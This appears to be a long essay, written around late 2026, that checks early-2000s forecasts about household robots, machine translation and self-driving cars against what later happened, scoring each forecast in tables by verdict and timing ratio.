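Gates gave no date, so the prediction can't be scored under the rules used here, but it was a good one. Floor cleaners made up more than 11.6 million of the 16.3 million personal and domestic robots sold in 2018. In 2025, companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids, or one for every 4,900 consumer robots, and the humanoids were meant for workplaces. McKinsey's *Japan’s $100 billion opportunity in general-purpose robotics* puts the 2025 market for general-purpose robots, in homes and everywhere else, at less than $1 billion.

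The argument around this prediction hasn't held up as well. Gates compared robotics in 2006 with personal computers in the mid-1970s. Both fields had expensive machines for industry, odd gadgets for hobbyists and no common standards. Without standards, anyone building a new robot had to start more or less from scratch. Prices were also falling. The price of a laser range finder, which a robot uses to measure distances, had dropped from about $10,000 to $2,000 in a few years.

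Gates wrote that the missing ingredient in the 1970s had been Microsoft BASIC, a programming language that let people write software for many different computers. Robotics needed something similar, and Microsoft had just built it. Its Robotics Studio was a set of programming tools that, among other things, helped programs handle several sensors at once. A simple robot program reads all its sensors, works out what to do, sends commands to the motors and repeats. If the robot reaches a staircase while the program is still processing old readings, it may fall. Microsoft's tools made it easier to process each sensor separately, so that the robot could brake in time.

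This was a real problem of organising software, which Microsoft was good at, and solving it was useful. Gates listed much harder problems in the same article, such as grasping objects of different sizes and textures, or telling an open door from a window. He expected researchers to solve them as computing got cheaper.

The analogy also conflicts somewhat with Gates's own prediction. The personal computer spread because one machine could do many jobs. You could buy it for word processing and later add software for games or accounts. Gates expected home robots to be specialised, and software can't add such different jobs to a specialised robot. For example, a robot vacuum can't be programmed to fold laundry because it has no arms.

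Gates was more cautious a year later in Scientific American's *CES Special* interview (2008). He said that robots had no single application that made everyone want one, except perhaps "the niche of the Roombas". He called cleaning up an apartment "really a tough problem" and wouldn't promise that the industry would grow the way the PC industry had. He also pointed out that people had taken more than 30 years to start routinely watching video on their computers. On that timescale, robots could take until the late 2030s to catch on, which makes the PC analogy hard to refute but less useful as a forecast.

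### Why floors came first

The robot vacuum succeeded because its makers could avoid most of the hard problems. Komatsu explained this in a review written when the product was about two years old. A factory robot works in a space arranged for it, but a home robot has to cope with a space arranged for people, which differs from one home to the next and changes while the robot is working. It needs to move around, recognise what is there, decide what to do next and avoid hurting anyone. But a robot that only vacuums can have a fairly simple shape and way of moving.

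The first Roomba barely had to recognise anything. It moved at random and changed direction when its touch sensor hit something. In 2003 it sold in Japan for around ¥40,000, while Electrolux's Trilobite, which could detect obstacles before hitting them, cost ¥290,000. Moving at random is inefficient, but it eventually covers most of a floor, so the first model could do without better sensing. Jurkat writes that most models now map the home with cameras and mop as well as vacuum.

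A robot vacuum cleaner also doesn't have to hold anything. It sucks up dirt of any shape and can treat anything too big to suck up as an obstacle. A robot that tidies a room has to pick those objects up. It has to tell a glass from a sock, find a way to grip each of them, use the right amount of force and know where they go.

Safety and reliability matter more for a bigger machine. The Roomba weighed 2.7 kg and stayed on the floor, while Honda's ASIMO weighed 43 kg and its predecessor P2 weighed 210 kg. Japanese law at the time required industrial robots to work in spaces completely separate from people, but a robot that helps someone out of bed has to work right next to them. A care robot also has to be more reliable than a vacuum, because dropping a patient even once could injure them, whereas a vacuum can clean a missed patch of carpet the next day.

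Komatsu expected pet robots to depend on novelty, and vacuum robots to spread steadily because people bought them for their usefulness. The review called their widespread use "highly likely" but gave no date. ASIMO ran for about 30 minutes on a battery, and companies could lease it to greet visitors.

Many forecasters at the time, including Hans Moravec, relied heavily on the falling price of computing. Computing did become far cheaper, which helped robots map rooms. It did much less to improve their hands, batteries and safety, which is probably why robots that depended on those improved so slowly.

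### The promised helpers

Japan had the most detailed plans for robots that would live with people. Komatsu wrote that the country longed for domestic robots to support the health and daily life of its older people, and listed 13 examples from companies and universities. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries planned to release Wakamaru, a communication robot, in 2004, and Sanyo planned a home health care robot for 2005. SECOM already sold My Spoon, which helped people eat. Even these plans were more modest than the phrase "robot helper" suggests. Only one of the 13, the American Roomba, did housework, and most of the others talked, guarded, entertained or helped with one specific disability.

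The bolder forecasts came from individuals. In about 2002, Joe Engelberger gave an estimate of about three years for a robot carer. Strictly, this can't be scored if the funding never came, but it still looks far too optimistic. In the summer of 2026, Rodney Brooks, who has worked in robotics for decades, wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that there was still no solid demonstration of a robot that could reliably do even one of the basic jobs of physical care, such as getting someone in or out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet.

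Moravec's forecast from the same time, that a robot cook was at least ten years away, was much more accurate. It was easier to get right, but it deserves some credit because Engelberger predicted a comparable machine much sooner. The IEEE Fellows who gave humanoid carers at least an even chance were asked about a 50-year period that does not end until 2056.

Bernard Louvat predicted that robots would be in homes, hospitals and "everywhere" within 20 years. Some homes and hospitals already had robots in 2002, so the forecast has to mean that robots would become common there. "Everywhere" is too vague to check. The part about homes came true early if cleaning robots count. By 2018 makers were selling more than 11 million floor cleaners a year, and the IFR described them as available in almost every convenience store. This verdict is generous, because Louvat's listeners may well have imagined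 more impressive robots than vacuum cleaners.

The most extreme forecast is in Elon University's *Forward 150*, an online timeline of predictions made in 2006 or earlier. It predicted that robots would become an accepted part of daily life by 2020 and almost completely take over physical work. The page attributes this entry only to "futurists and technology experts", and describes unattributed items as ones many experts already considered likely. A separate list on the same page comes from British Telecom's Technology Timeline, which Ian Neild and Ian Pearson compiled in 2005 from science and technology reports around the world. Its predictions for 2016 to 2025 include electronic pets outnumbering living ones, wars fought entirely between robot armies, and autonomous factories that "make everything".

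Robots have done best in factories, but even there people still do much of the work. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) reports a world average of 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea has the highest ratio, roughly one for every nine. A robot may do the work of several people, so these ratios don't measure the share of work robots do. But they fall far short of an almost complete takeover, and robots have changed work such as nursing, plumbing and cleaning bathrooms much less.

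### Humanoids in late 2026

Companies now sell humanoid robots. The IFR's figure of about 7,000 sold in 2025 covers robots taller than 140 cm that are meant for commercial and professional use, excluding those for research and entertainment. ASIMO, at 120 cm, would have been too short to count. Companies bought about 117,500 professional robots for transport and logistics in the same year. The IFR's numbers come from a sample of 238 suppliers and aren't scaled up to the whole industry, so the true total for humanoids may be higher.

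Makers of humanoid robots argue that recent advances in AI, sensors and control systems have finally made a general-purpose machine practical. A robot with a human shape could use buildings and tools designed for people, so one model could in principle do many jobs. The IFR, whose members include manufacturers, calls the pilot projects impressive but says that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. It lists safety standards, the cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case as obstacles, particularly in industry. These admissions are more credible because a trade association has an incentive to be positive about its newest market.

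Remote operation also affects what we should count. IFR (2025) classifies an arm that a person controls from a distance as a "robotic device", not a robot. A humanoid that folds towels while somebody elsewhere moves its arms may be useful, and the recordings may help engineers train the next version, but the folding isn't evidence that the robot can do it on its own.

Brooks is much more negative. He says no laboratory has demonstrated a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between the furniture. He calls the videos of humanoids doing housework "humanoid theater" and says they are filmed on sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. He also cites a 2019 film, made by a carmaker and a humanoid company, in which a robot steps out of a van and delivers a parcel to a front door. Although the street was tidy and the robot had only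 three steps to climb, Brooks thinks robots are still not much closer to doing this for real. He adds in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems.

Brooks isn't a neutral observer either. One of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and another makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories, so he has spent his career backing machines that don't look like people. His test is also demanding. A humanoid that worked only in tidy, single-storey flats would fail it but might still sell well. But his experience of real homes is hard to match, and he and the IFR mostly agree on the main facts. Neither describes a humanoid that does general housework unaided in an ordinary home.

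### The scores

The two short industry forecasts are measured in months, and the others in calendar years.

| Forecast | Forecaster type | Made | Date named | Outcome | Verdict | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home robot market of ¥1.5 trillion (Japan Robot Association) | Industry body | 2001 | 2010 | Reached in about 2021 on the higher estimate | Late | At least 2.2 |
| Robots in homes, hospitals and "everywhere" (Louvat) | Company | About 2002 | 2022 | Floor cleaners common by 2018 | Early, read generously | 0.8 |
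| Robot carer in three years (Engelberger) | Company | About 2002 | About 2005 | Still absent, but depended on funding | Unscorable | None |
| Robot cook at least ten years off (Moravec) | Academic or engineer | About 2002 | Not before 2012 | Still absent in 2012 | On time | None |
| Four million more household robots (UNECE and IFR) | Industry body | 2004 | 2007 | About 2.8 million by then | Late | About 1.4 |
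| Seven million more personal robots (UNECE and IFR) | Industry body | 2005 | 2008 | About 5.1 million by then | Late | About 1.4 |
| Robots do almost all physical work (Elon University's timeline) | Futurist, unsigned | 2006 or earlier | 2020 | People still do most of it | Not yet | More than 1.4 |
| Robot in every Korean home, as UPI reported it | Government | 2006 | 2020 | Far from every home | Not yet | More than 1.4 |
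| Robot in every Korean home, as Gates reported it | Government | By 2007 | 2013 | Far from every home | Not yet | More than 3 |
| Personal robots worth $50 billion a year (Japanese Robot Association) | Industry body | By 2007 | 2025 | Roughly $8 billion to $19 billion | Not yet | More than 1 |
| Most home robots do one job (Gates) | Company | 2007 | None | Correct so far | Unscorable | None |

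## Did machine translation arrive when predicted?

Machine translation came much closer to its forecasts than household robots did, but how close depends on the goal. Useful text translation was already arriving when most of the forecasters wrote. Live speech translation reached phones roughly when IBM and Google had suggested, but took years longer to spread. As of December 2026, people still dispute whether machines can match professional translators.

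### How computers translated in 2005

The newer systems of 2005 learned from texts that people had already translated, such as the records of a parliament with two official languages. A program lined up the matching sentences and counted how often short phrases in one language occurred with short phrases in the other. The result was a large table of phrases, each with several possible translations and their probabilities. A second table, built from English text alone, recorded which words tend to follow which.

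To translate a foreign sentence *f*, the program searched for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*f* | *e*) × P(*e*). The first factor measures how well the two sentences correspond, and the second measures how likely *e* is in English. Suppose the phrase table gives the German *starker Regen* a probability of 0.5 for "strong rain" and 0.4 for "heavy rain". If "heavy rain" is 20 times as common in English, its combined score is 16 times as high, so the program chooses it without using any information about weather.

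This method processed only a few words at a time, so it could easily lose a German verb at the end of a long sentence, or a pronoun that referred to someone in the previous one. It also needed large collections of paired text, which most languages don't have.

In 2014, researchers began replacing the tables with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting their many internal numbers. These networks take in the whole sentence and write the translation word by word, basing each word on the original sentence and the translation so far. Google began switching its translation service to neural networks in 2016. Today's large language models learn mostly from ordinary text, so they can use the context of a whole document and depend less on paired translations.

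Speech is harder to translate than text, because the computer must first work out what the person said. The *TAUS Speech-to-Speech Translation Technology Report* (Seligman, Waibel and Joscelyne, 2017) gives the example of a program that transcribes "Far East" as "forest" and translates it into Spanish as *selva*. The listener can't guess the original, because *selva* doesn't sound like "Far East" or mean anything similar.

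### DARPA's 95% target

In 2005 DARPA started a programme called GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation) to translate Arabic and Mandarin Chinese broadcasts and documents into English. It hired three teams, led by IBM, SRI International and BBN Technologies, and threatened to drop the weakest each year. The goal was 90 to 95% accuracy by 2010, according to a November 2006 report in The Spokesman-Review, *Nothing is getting lost in translation*. *Language Research at DARPA* (Olive, 2006), by the programme's manager, put the starting accuracy at 55% for text and 35% for speech.

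To measure accuracy, an editor corrected the machine's English until it meant the same as a careful human translation. Accuracy was 1 minus the ratio of corrections to words. Olive's example is a 33-word sentence about an assassination in the Iraqi city of Baquba. The program translated "Baquba" as "penalty" and garbled the name of al-Qaeda. The editor made 11 corrections, so the sentence scored 67%. A reader could tell that somebody had been assassinated, but not where or by whom.

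At 95% accuracy, the editor would make one correction every 20 words. Going from 55% to 95% meant cutting the errors in text from 45 per 100 words to 5, a ninefold reduction. The first-year targets of 75% for text and 65% for speech required cutting errors by a little under half. The teams largely met these targets, and DARPA kept all three teams.

Later targets were harder. For the third year, DARPA wanted 85% accuracy on 85% of the Arabic speech and 80% on 80% of the Mandarin, according to Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN*. *AGILE*, the BBN team's own report (Makhoul, 2010), says the team passed all four of its Arabic tests that year but only one of the four in Chinese. It still did better than the other teams. Makhoul adds that human translators were also less accurate from Chinese than from Arabic.

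Speech Technology's *BBN Works to Improve Rapid Foreign Language Processing* reported that BBN hoped to reach 90% in the programme's final year. The programme therefore almost certainly missed its 95% target, although the bottom of the 90 to 95% range may have been within reach for the easiest material. The Spokesman-Review questioned whether even people were 95% precise. We rate the prediction "late" because machines have improved so much since, but we can't say in which year they passed 95% because later evaluations use other measures.

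Translations that were well short of 95% accurate were already useful. According to Olive's slides, by May 2005 US Central Command was collecting 5,000 Arabic documents a week with the help of translation software and sending only 300 of them to human translators. An analyst who reads no Arabic can use a bad translation to decide which documents to have translated properly. MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes a similar use of GALE's news-monitoring systems for Arabic television.

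The public got similar machine translation on the web. By October 2007, Google had replaced the rule-based software it licensed from Systran with its own statistical system, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011). The system covered 52 languages by March 2010, according to Franz Och, who led the work (Los Angeles Times, 2010). Machine translation good enough to get the gist of a text therefore dates from about 2005 for military analysts and from the late 2000s for everybody else.

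### IBM's five years

In 2006 IBM published the first of its "Next Five in Five" lists, which named five innovations it expected to change people's lives within five years. One was real-time speech translation. IBM said that phones, handheld devices and cars would all have it and that it would pervade "every part of business and society", according to eWeek's *IBM Offers Sneak Preview of ITs Coming Attractions* (2007). IBM also said it would eliminate the language barrier in the global economy and in social life.

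George Pohle of IBM presented the same list in San Jose, but IT World Canada reports a much weaker claim, that the innovations could be on the market by 2012. Pohle also demonstrated a laptop translation program that US forces were trying out in Iraq. It displayed Pohle's English phrase and then an Arabic translation, but Pohle couldn't get it to say the Arabic aloud.

Brian Jackson of ITBusiness.ca reviewed IBM's five-year predictions from 2006 in about 2011 and gave speech translation a "Fail". IBM's system for free conversation was still in development, and a test version of Google Translate could turn speech into translated text for some languages, but not very well. Even translations of written text were often confusing or funny. Jackson wasn't a harsh marker, since he passed three of the other four predictions. CRN's *IBM Predicts Tech Innovations In Five Years* called IBM's record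 "spotty" and listed immediate speech translation among the 2006 predictions, but didn't give it a separate verdict.

Jackson was grading the strong version of the forecast, in which everyone uses the technology. Pohle's weak version was more accurate. Google added an experimental conversation mode for English and Spanish to its Android app in January 2011, and Microsoft opened a trial of Skype Translator, which translated spoken calls, in December 2014. Use spread more slowly. Seligman and colleagues wrote in March 2017 that the technology's entry into widespread use "has begun", though they were writing for an industry that had reason to be enthusiastic.

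IBM's forecast therefore has a timing ratio of 0.8 if it was about a product and at least 2 if it was about adoption. The second score is fairer because IBM's list described adoption. Translation software still hasn't eliminated the language barrier.

### Two forecasts about telephones

Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 1999 book that translating telephones would be in common use for many pairs of languages by 2009. Ratings of the book's overall accuracy vary widely, but this is one of the easier predictions to judge. Hardly anybody was using such a telephone in 2009. If common use started in about 2017, the prediction took at least 18 years to come true instead of ten.

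Och, a Google researcher, was more careful, telling a British newspaper in February 2010 that software for translating spoken conversation should "work reasonably well in a few years' time". The newspaper promised a translator phone in its headline, and the *Daily Mail* advised its readers not to bother learning foreign languages, according to Silicon UK. Google had to explain that it wasn't about to launch such a phone. A month later, in *Google translation app could break language barriers via phone* (2010), Och made much the same prediction to the Los Angeles Times, describing a tool that people would find useful "a few years down the road".

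"A few years" is vague. If it means up to five, Och's deadline was early 2015, a few weeks after the Skype trial opened, and the forecast was on time. If speech translation only began to work reasonably well in 2017, the forecast was late, with a ratio of 1.4. Either way, it was a good forecast. Och was running one of the largest translation projects in the world and was only looking a few years ahead. Och also claimed less than Kurzweil or IBM, since a tool can be useful long before it is common.

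### People who expected a longer wait

Most of the doubters didn't give dates. In Speech Technology's *Automating the Tower of Babel* (2004), Yuqing Gao, who led IBM's work on two-way speech translation, said that systems couldn't yet follow a conversation outside the subject they were built for. Gao called that ability "the future" and "our goal". At the time, US troops carried handheld translators that mostly worked from a fixed list of phrases. The linguist David Crystal, whom the British newspaper quoted as a sceptic of Och's forecast, named regional accents and fast speech as the obstacles but didn't say how long they would take to overcome.

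The IEEE Fellows survey is the best evidence that people expected a long wait. Most of the respondents who thought commercial machine translation was likely put it more than ten years away. Systran was already selling translation software in 2006, so they must have had something better in mind, and the forecast can't be scored without knowing what. Most of them were too cautious if they meant a useful service for everyday text, but they were right to expect more than ten years if they meant software that could replace a professional.

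Traders on the Foresight Exchange put the chance of machine translation by 2015 at 67%. Useful text translation had arrived by then, but professional-quality translation had not, so whether the traders did well depends on which of the two they were betting on.

In November 2006, Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher at Microsoft, predicted that within 50 years "translation and interpretation systems will catalyze unprecedented understanding and cooperation between people" (Horvitz, 2006). The deadline is 2056, so the forecast is still open. The systems already exist, but the unprecedented understanding is harder to find, and it isn't clear what would count as evidence for it.

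Other parts of the same forecast also look accurate so far. Horvitz expected systems that people would perceive as intelligent to help them work, learn, plan and create, and they now do. Horvitz also expected automated scientists to form and test theories and produce several world-changing breakthroughs by mid-century. AI systems have started on that work, with more than 20 years left. Horvitz didn't foresee how early much of this would come, but the forecast was only that it would happen "within 50 years".

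### How good is machine translation in 2026?

The best evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where researchers enter their systems in an annual contest and people rate the results. In 2025 the organisers chose texts for their difficulty. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) that the human translations made the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, raters preferred at least one machine system.

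In 2026, translations that people wrote from scratch ranked first, ahead of every machine system. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed that year's ratings, in which annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it out of 100. Translations that people produced by correcting a machine's draft ranked second if every document counts equally, but eighth, below six of the competing systems, if every passage does. The ranking is approximate because the human translations covered six of the 16 language pairs and the annotators rated different sets of passages for different systems.

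These results make it hard to say when machines matched human translators, or whether they have, because the human standard depends on who did the work, how much time they had and whether they translated from scratch. On written text in major languages, the best systems are now within the quality range of professional translators. That exceeds most forecasts from the 2000s, but it doesn't mean machines match a good translator on everything.

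Machine translation is still weak on speech. Kocmi and colleagues found speech the hardest material to translate in 2025, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots. Leading systems in the 2025 contest also struggled with non-standard writing, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

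Rare languages used to be machine translation's most obvious weakness, but the strongest models now handle them only slightly worse than common ones. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's technical report on its new translation models, compares many systems by having two AI models score each translation out of 100. The last column below covers translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh in Arabic script, and Cantonese.

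| System | English and 31 other well-supported languages | English and 64 lower-resource languages | Mandarin and five minority or regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95 | 94 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95 | 95 | 91 |
| Gemma 4 31B (smaller, downloadable) | 93 | 86 | 51 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89 | 79 | 56 |

A Uyghur translation may therefore be good or poor, depending on the software. Smaller models can fail completely. When Kanojia and colleagues asked an older Tencent model to translate into Armenian or Kazakh, it produced 375 documents in the wrong script. Tencent's comparison also left out three of the languages in the 2026 contest, Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi, so it may overstate how well software now handles rare languages.

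The AI judges are another reason for caution. A different AI judge gave GPT-6.1 Sol only 72 in the last column. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes an AI judge that, on average, ranked corrected machine translations first and translations written from scratch in the middle, whereas human raters ranked the translations from scratch first. The judge may have penalised translators for departing from the structure of the original, which good translators often do on purpose.

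Even in well-supported languages, mistakes are common enough that people still need to check important documents. When Tencent examined 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model, 56% had at least one accuracy problem and 21% omitted or added something. Tencent's new model cut mistranslations by 43%, which would still leave roughly a third of the texts with mistranslations. It is a small model built to run cheaply, so these figures don't apply to the strongest systems.

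### Right about the result, wrong about the method?

DARPA's plan is the clearest case of this. Olive's slides explain how the programme would get from statistical translation to 95% accuracy. Researchers would combine statistics with linguistic rules and build software to analyse each sentence's grammar, pick out the names and work out who did what to whom. The systems that came closest to human quality mostly don't have separate parts for these tasks. They learned to handle grammar and names from examples, while learning to predict text. Olive was right that translation software had to keep track of who did what to whom, but wrong to think that engineers would have to build that in.

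In 2011, Douglas Heintzman, a director at IBM, suggested that Watson, the company's quiz-playing computer, might improve translation because it understood meaning, unlike systems that relied on brute-force analysis of language. Training translation systems on enormous amounts of text turned out to work much better than he had implied.

Gao thought that joining a speech recogniser to a separate translator would never be satisfactory, because each would add its own errors. Gao wanted to treat the whole process as one task that took account of the earlier conversation. Transcripts still caused trouble in 2025, which suggests that Gao had identified a real problem, though the field went on to solve it without the multi-level grammatical analysis that Gao's team used. Och expected phones to cope with speech by getting used to their owner's voice, but recognisers trained on many thousands of voices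 could eventually understand strangers too.

Charles King, an analyst who commented on IBM's list in 2007, thought speech translation was just a matter of time because it depended on increasingly powerful processors. Faster processors did help, since neural networks need a lot of computing. But although processors had improved as expected by 2012, speech translation still wasn't good, because researchers hadn't yet found the method that would use that computing power.

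The forecasters were mostly right that machines would translate well, but several were wrong about how, which makes their dates less impressive. DARPA set its deadline by assuming that steady work on known methods would be enough, but those methods improved quickly at first and then fell short. The later improvement came from neural networks, which none of these forecasts had allowed for. If neural networks had taken another ten years, the same forecasts, based on the same reasoning, would look much worse.

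| Forecast | Forecaster type | Made | Date named | Outcome | Verdict | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating telephones in common use (Kurzweil) | Futurist | 1999 | 2009 | Wide use only beginning in 2017 | Late | At least 1.8 |
| 75% accuracy for text and 65% for speech (GALE) | Government | 2005 | 2006 | Largely met | On time | 1 |
| 95% accuracy from Arabic and Chinese (GALE) | Government | 2005 | 2010 | Best team hoped for 90% in the final year | Late, year of arrival unknown | More than 1 |
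| Speech translation throughout business and society (IBM) | Company | 2006 | 2011 | Wide use only beginning in 2017 | Late | At least 2 |
| Speech translation on the market (Pohle, IBM) | Company | 2007 | 2012 | Experimental phone version in 2011 | Early, read generously | 0.8 |
| Commercial machine translation more than ten years off (most IEEE Fellows who thought it likely) | Academic or engineer | 2006 | Not before 2016 | Depends on the quality they meant | Unscorable | None |
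| Translation systems bring unprecedented understanding (Horvitz) | Academic or engineer | 2006 | 2056 | Systems exist, effect unclear | Open | None |
| Speech translation works reasonably well in "a few years" (Och) | Company | 2010 | About 2015 | Public trial on Skype in December 2014 | On time | About 1 |

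## Did self-driving cars arrive when predicted?

Driverless taxis arrived about three years later than Google's co-founder had forecast. Carmakers had promised to sell driverless cars to the public, but they still don't sell any.

### From the desert to mock city streets

Most of the forecasts followed three races that DARPA held to speed up work on driverless vehicles. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, competing for $1 million. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went farthest but got stuck after 7.4 miles, and nobody won the prize. DARPA held a second race in October 2005 on a 132-mile course. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours.

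The 2007 race moved to the streets of a disused air force base in Victorville, California. Eleven finalists had to drive about 60 miles alongside each other and cars with human drivers. They had to obey California's traffic laws, park, and give way at junctions. Six finished. The winner was Boss, a Chevrolet that Carnegie Mellon had converted with support from General Motors.

The best distance had risen nearly 18-fold in 19 months, and two years later the cars could drive in traffic. Expectations rose too, though in early 2006, after the second race, traders on the Foresight Exchange still put the chance of driverless cars by 2015 at only 15%, and many of the IEEE Fellows were doubtful even over a much longer period. GM published its forecast two months after Boss won. Google hired several of the leading racers and began its own project in 2009, so its optimism came from people who had built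 working cars.

A race only tests whether a car can finish a course once. The 11 finalists in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge drove at most about 660 miles in total, and two of them hit each other, whereas American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every half a million miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how much driving a real safety test would take. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive some 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. The engineers of 2007 had no way to know how far they were from that standard. Waymo,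 which grew out of Google's project, now drives 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Even at that pace, the test would take more than 16 months.

### The left turn across traffic

In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which work computers would take over. They thought driving would be very hard to automate.

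Levy and Murnane argued that computers follow rules, so a programmer who wants to automate a task has to know the rules for it. A driver who turns left across oncoming traffic judges speeds and gaps, watches for pedestrians and guesses what other people will do, without being able to explain exactly how. Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would replicate what the driver does. The engineers at NIST were far more confident and thought they could finish the rules in two person-years.

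Three years later, self-driving cars were making that turn in DARPA's qualifying rounds at Victorville, where they had to merge into moving traffic and turn across it. Programmers could write rules for this without copying how a human drives, because the cars' lasers and radar measured the distance and speed of oncoming cars. A car 80 metres away and travelling at 13 metres a second will arrive in about six seconds, which leaves time for a turn that takes four.

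That calculation is enough for a mock city but not for a real one, where a pedestrian may hesitate at the kerb or an oncoming driver may slow down and wave. For such cases, engineers increasingly turned to programs that learn from examples. So the premise that people have to discover the rules themselves before a computer can use them was wrong.

In 2005, Stanley had already shown how this could work. Its lasers could identify safe ground only a short distance ahead, which limited its speed. Its camera could see further but couldn't distinguish a road from scrub. Stanford's program therefore sampled the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found safe and looked for similar colours further away. It kept updating the colours as the light and the surface changed, so nobody had to write a rule describing a desert road.

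Levy and Murnane gave no date, so their argument can't be scored as a forecast. They were wrong about what computers could learn, but they identified a real difficulty. The situations that driverless cars still handle poorly in 2026, such as roadworks and police officers directing traffic, are ones where people rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

### What the forecasters promised

The earliest target came from a US defence law of October 2000, in which Congress set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA held its races partly to help meet that goal. The law specified "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a tank that a soldier steered by radio would have counted.

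The military still missed the target by a long way. It bought thousands of small robots, but mostly for jobs such as bomb disposal. In 2009 the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, the army programme developing many of the unmanned vehicles. Soldiers still ride in nearly all of the army's tanks and armoured vehicles. The timing ratio is more than 1.7.

GM said in January 2008 that it planned to test driverless cars by 2015 and have them on the road around 2018. It expected owners to use driverless mode on highways first and keep driving themselves on local streets. The closest thing carmakers sell today still needs a person in the driver's seat. For example, Mercedes-Benz began selling a system in Germany in 2022 that let drivers look away from the road in slow motorway traffic but required them to be ready to take over. GM's forecast therefore counts as "not yet", with a ratio of more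 than 1.8.

In September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars at Google's headquarters, the company's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could count on one hand the years until "ordinary people can experience this". That sets a deadline of 2017. Waymo started giving rides to selected members of the public in Phoenix that year, but with a safety driver in the car. It opened its driverless service there to everybody in October 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast, or 1.6 times his five-year limit.

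How late Brin's forecast was depends on who counts as "ordinary people," because Waymo usually lets people in gradually. In Dallas, for instance, it began with a waiting list in February 2026 and carried nearly 150,000 people from the list before opening to anyone with the app in August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). If you count the first few people who rode without a safety driver in Phoenix, the forecast was a little less late.

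Nissan promised in August 2013 to be ready to sell several models with "Autonomous Drive" by 2020. Its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, supported this by noting that the company had kept an earlier promise to sell an electric car by 2010. That was weak evidence, since engineers already knew how to build an electric car. By 2019 Nissan was selling a system in Japan that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways, but they had to keep watching the road.

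Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric carmaker Tesla, made a more careful forecast in 2013 than in later years. He told the *Financial Times* that September that Tesla should be able to automate 90% of miles driven within three years, and described the last few per cent as incredibly hard. A person would still have to drive the remaining miles, so this wasn't a forecast of driverless cars. Tesla released its first Autopilot software in 2015, but it was mainly for highways, and the driver had to supervise. Tesla didn't make its city-driving software available to all its North American buyers until late 2022, and they had to supervise that too. If supervised driving counts, the forecast took about nine years to come true instead of three.

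The IEEE made the boldest forecast about adoption. In September 2012 it announced that a group of its expert members expected driverless vehicles to make up as much as 75% of cars on the road by 2040. Taken literally, "as much as" allows any smaller number, so the most reasonable testable reading is that roughly three-quarters of cars will be driverless by then.

That forecast is still open, but meeting it would require very fast growth. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, repeats Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in each city, and the ten largest city fleets total at least 3,600 cars. Americans own nearly 300 million vehicles. For three-quarters of those to be driverless by 2040, a fleet of that size would have to more than double every year for 14 years. The average American car is also over 12 years old, so carmakers would have to switch most of their production to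 driverless models well before 2040.

### Driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo now belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and leads the American market by a wide margin. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By mid-November it had 15. In late October it also expanded its service areas in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

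The most detailed figures come from California, where companies must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard writes in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. But rides for the whole quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter, to 4.08 million.

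Waymo runs a real transport service, but a small one. In three months, it gave roughly one ride for every ten of California's approximately 39 million residents. Across the country, its 50 million miles a quarter are about one in every 16,000 miles Americans drive.

The service may also be expensive to run. Waymo's cars drove nearly 48% of their California miles that quarter without a passenger, up from 41% the quarter before. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. The division includes other businesses, so the loss isn't all Waymo's.

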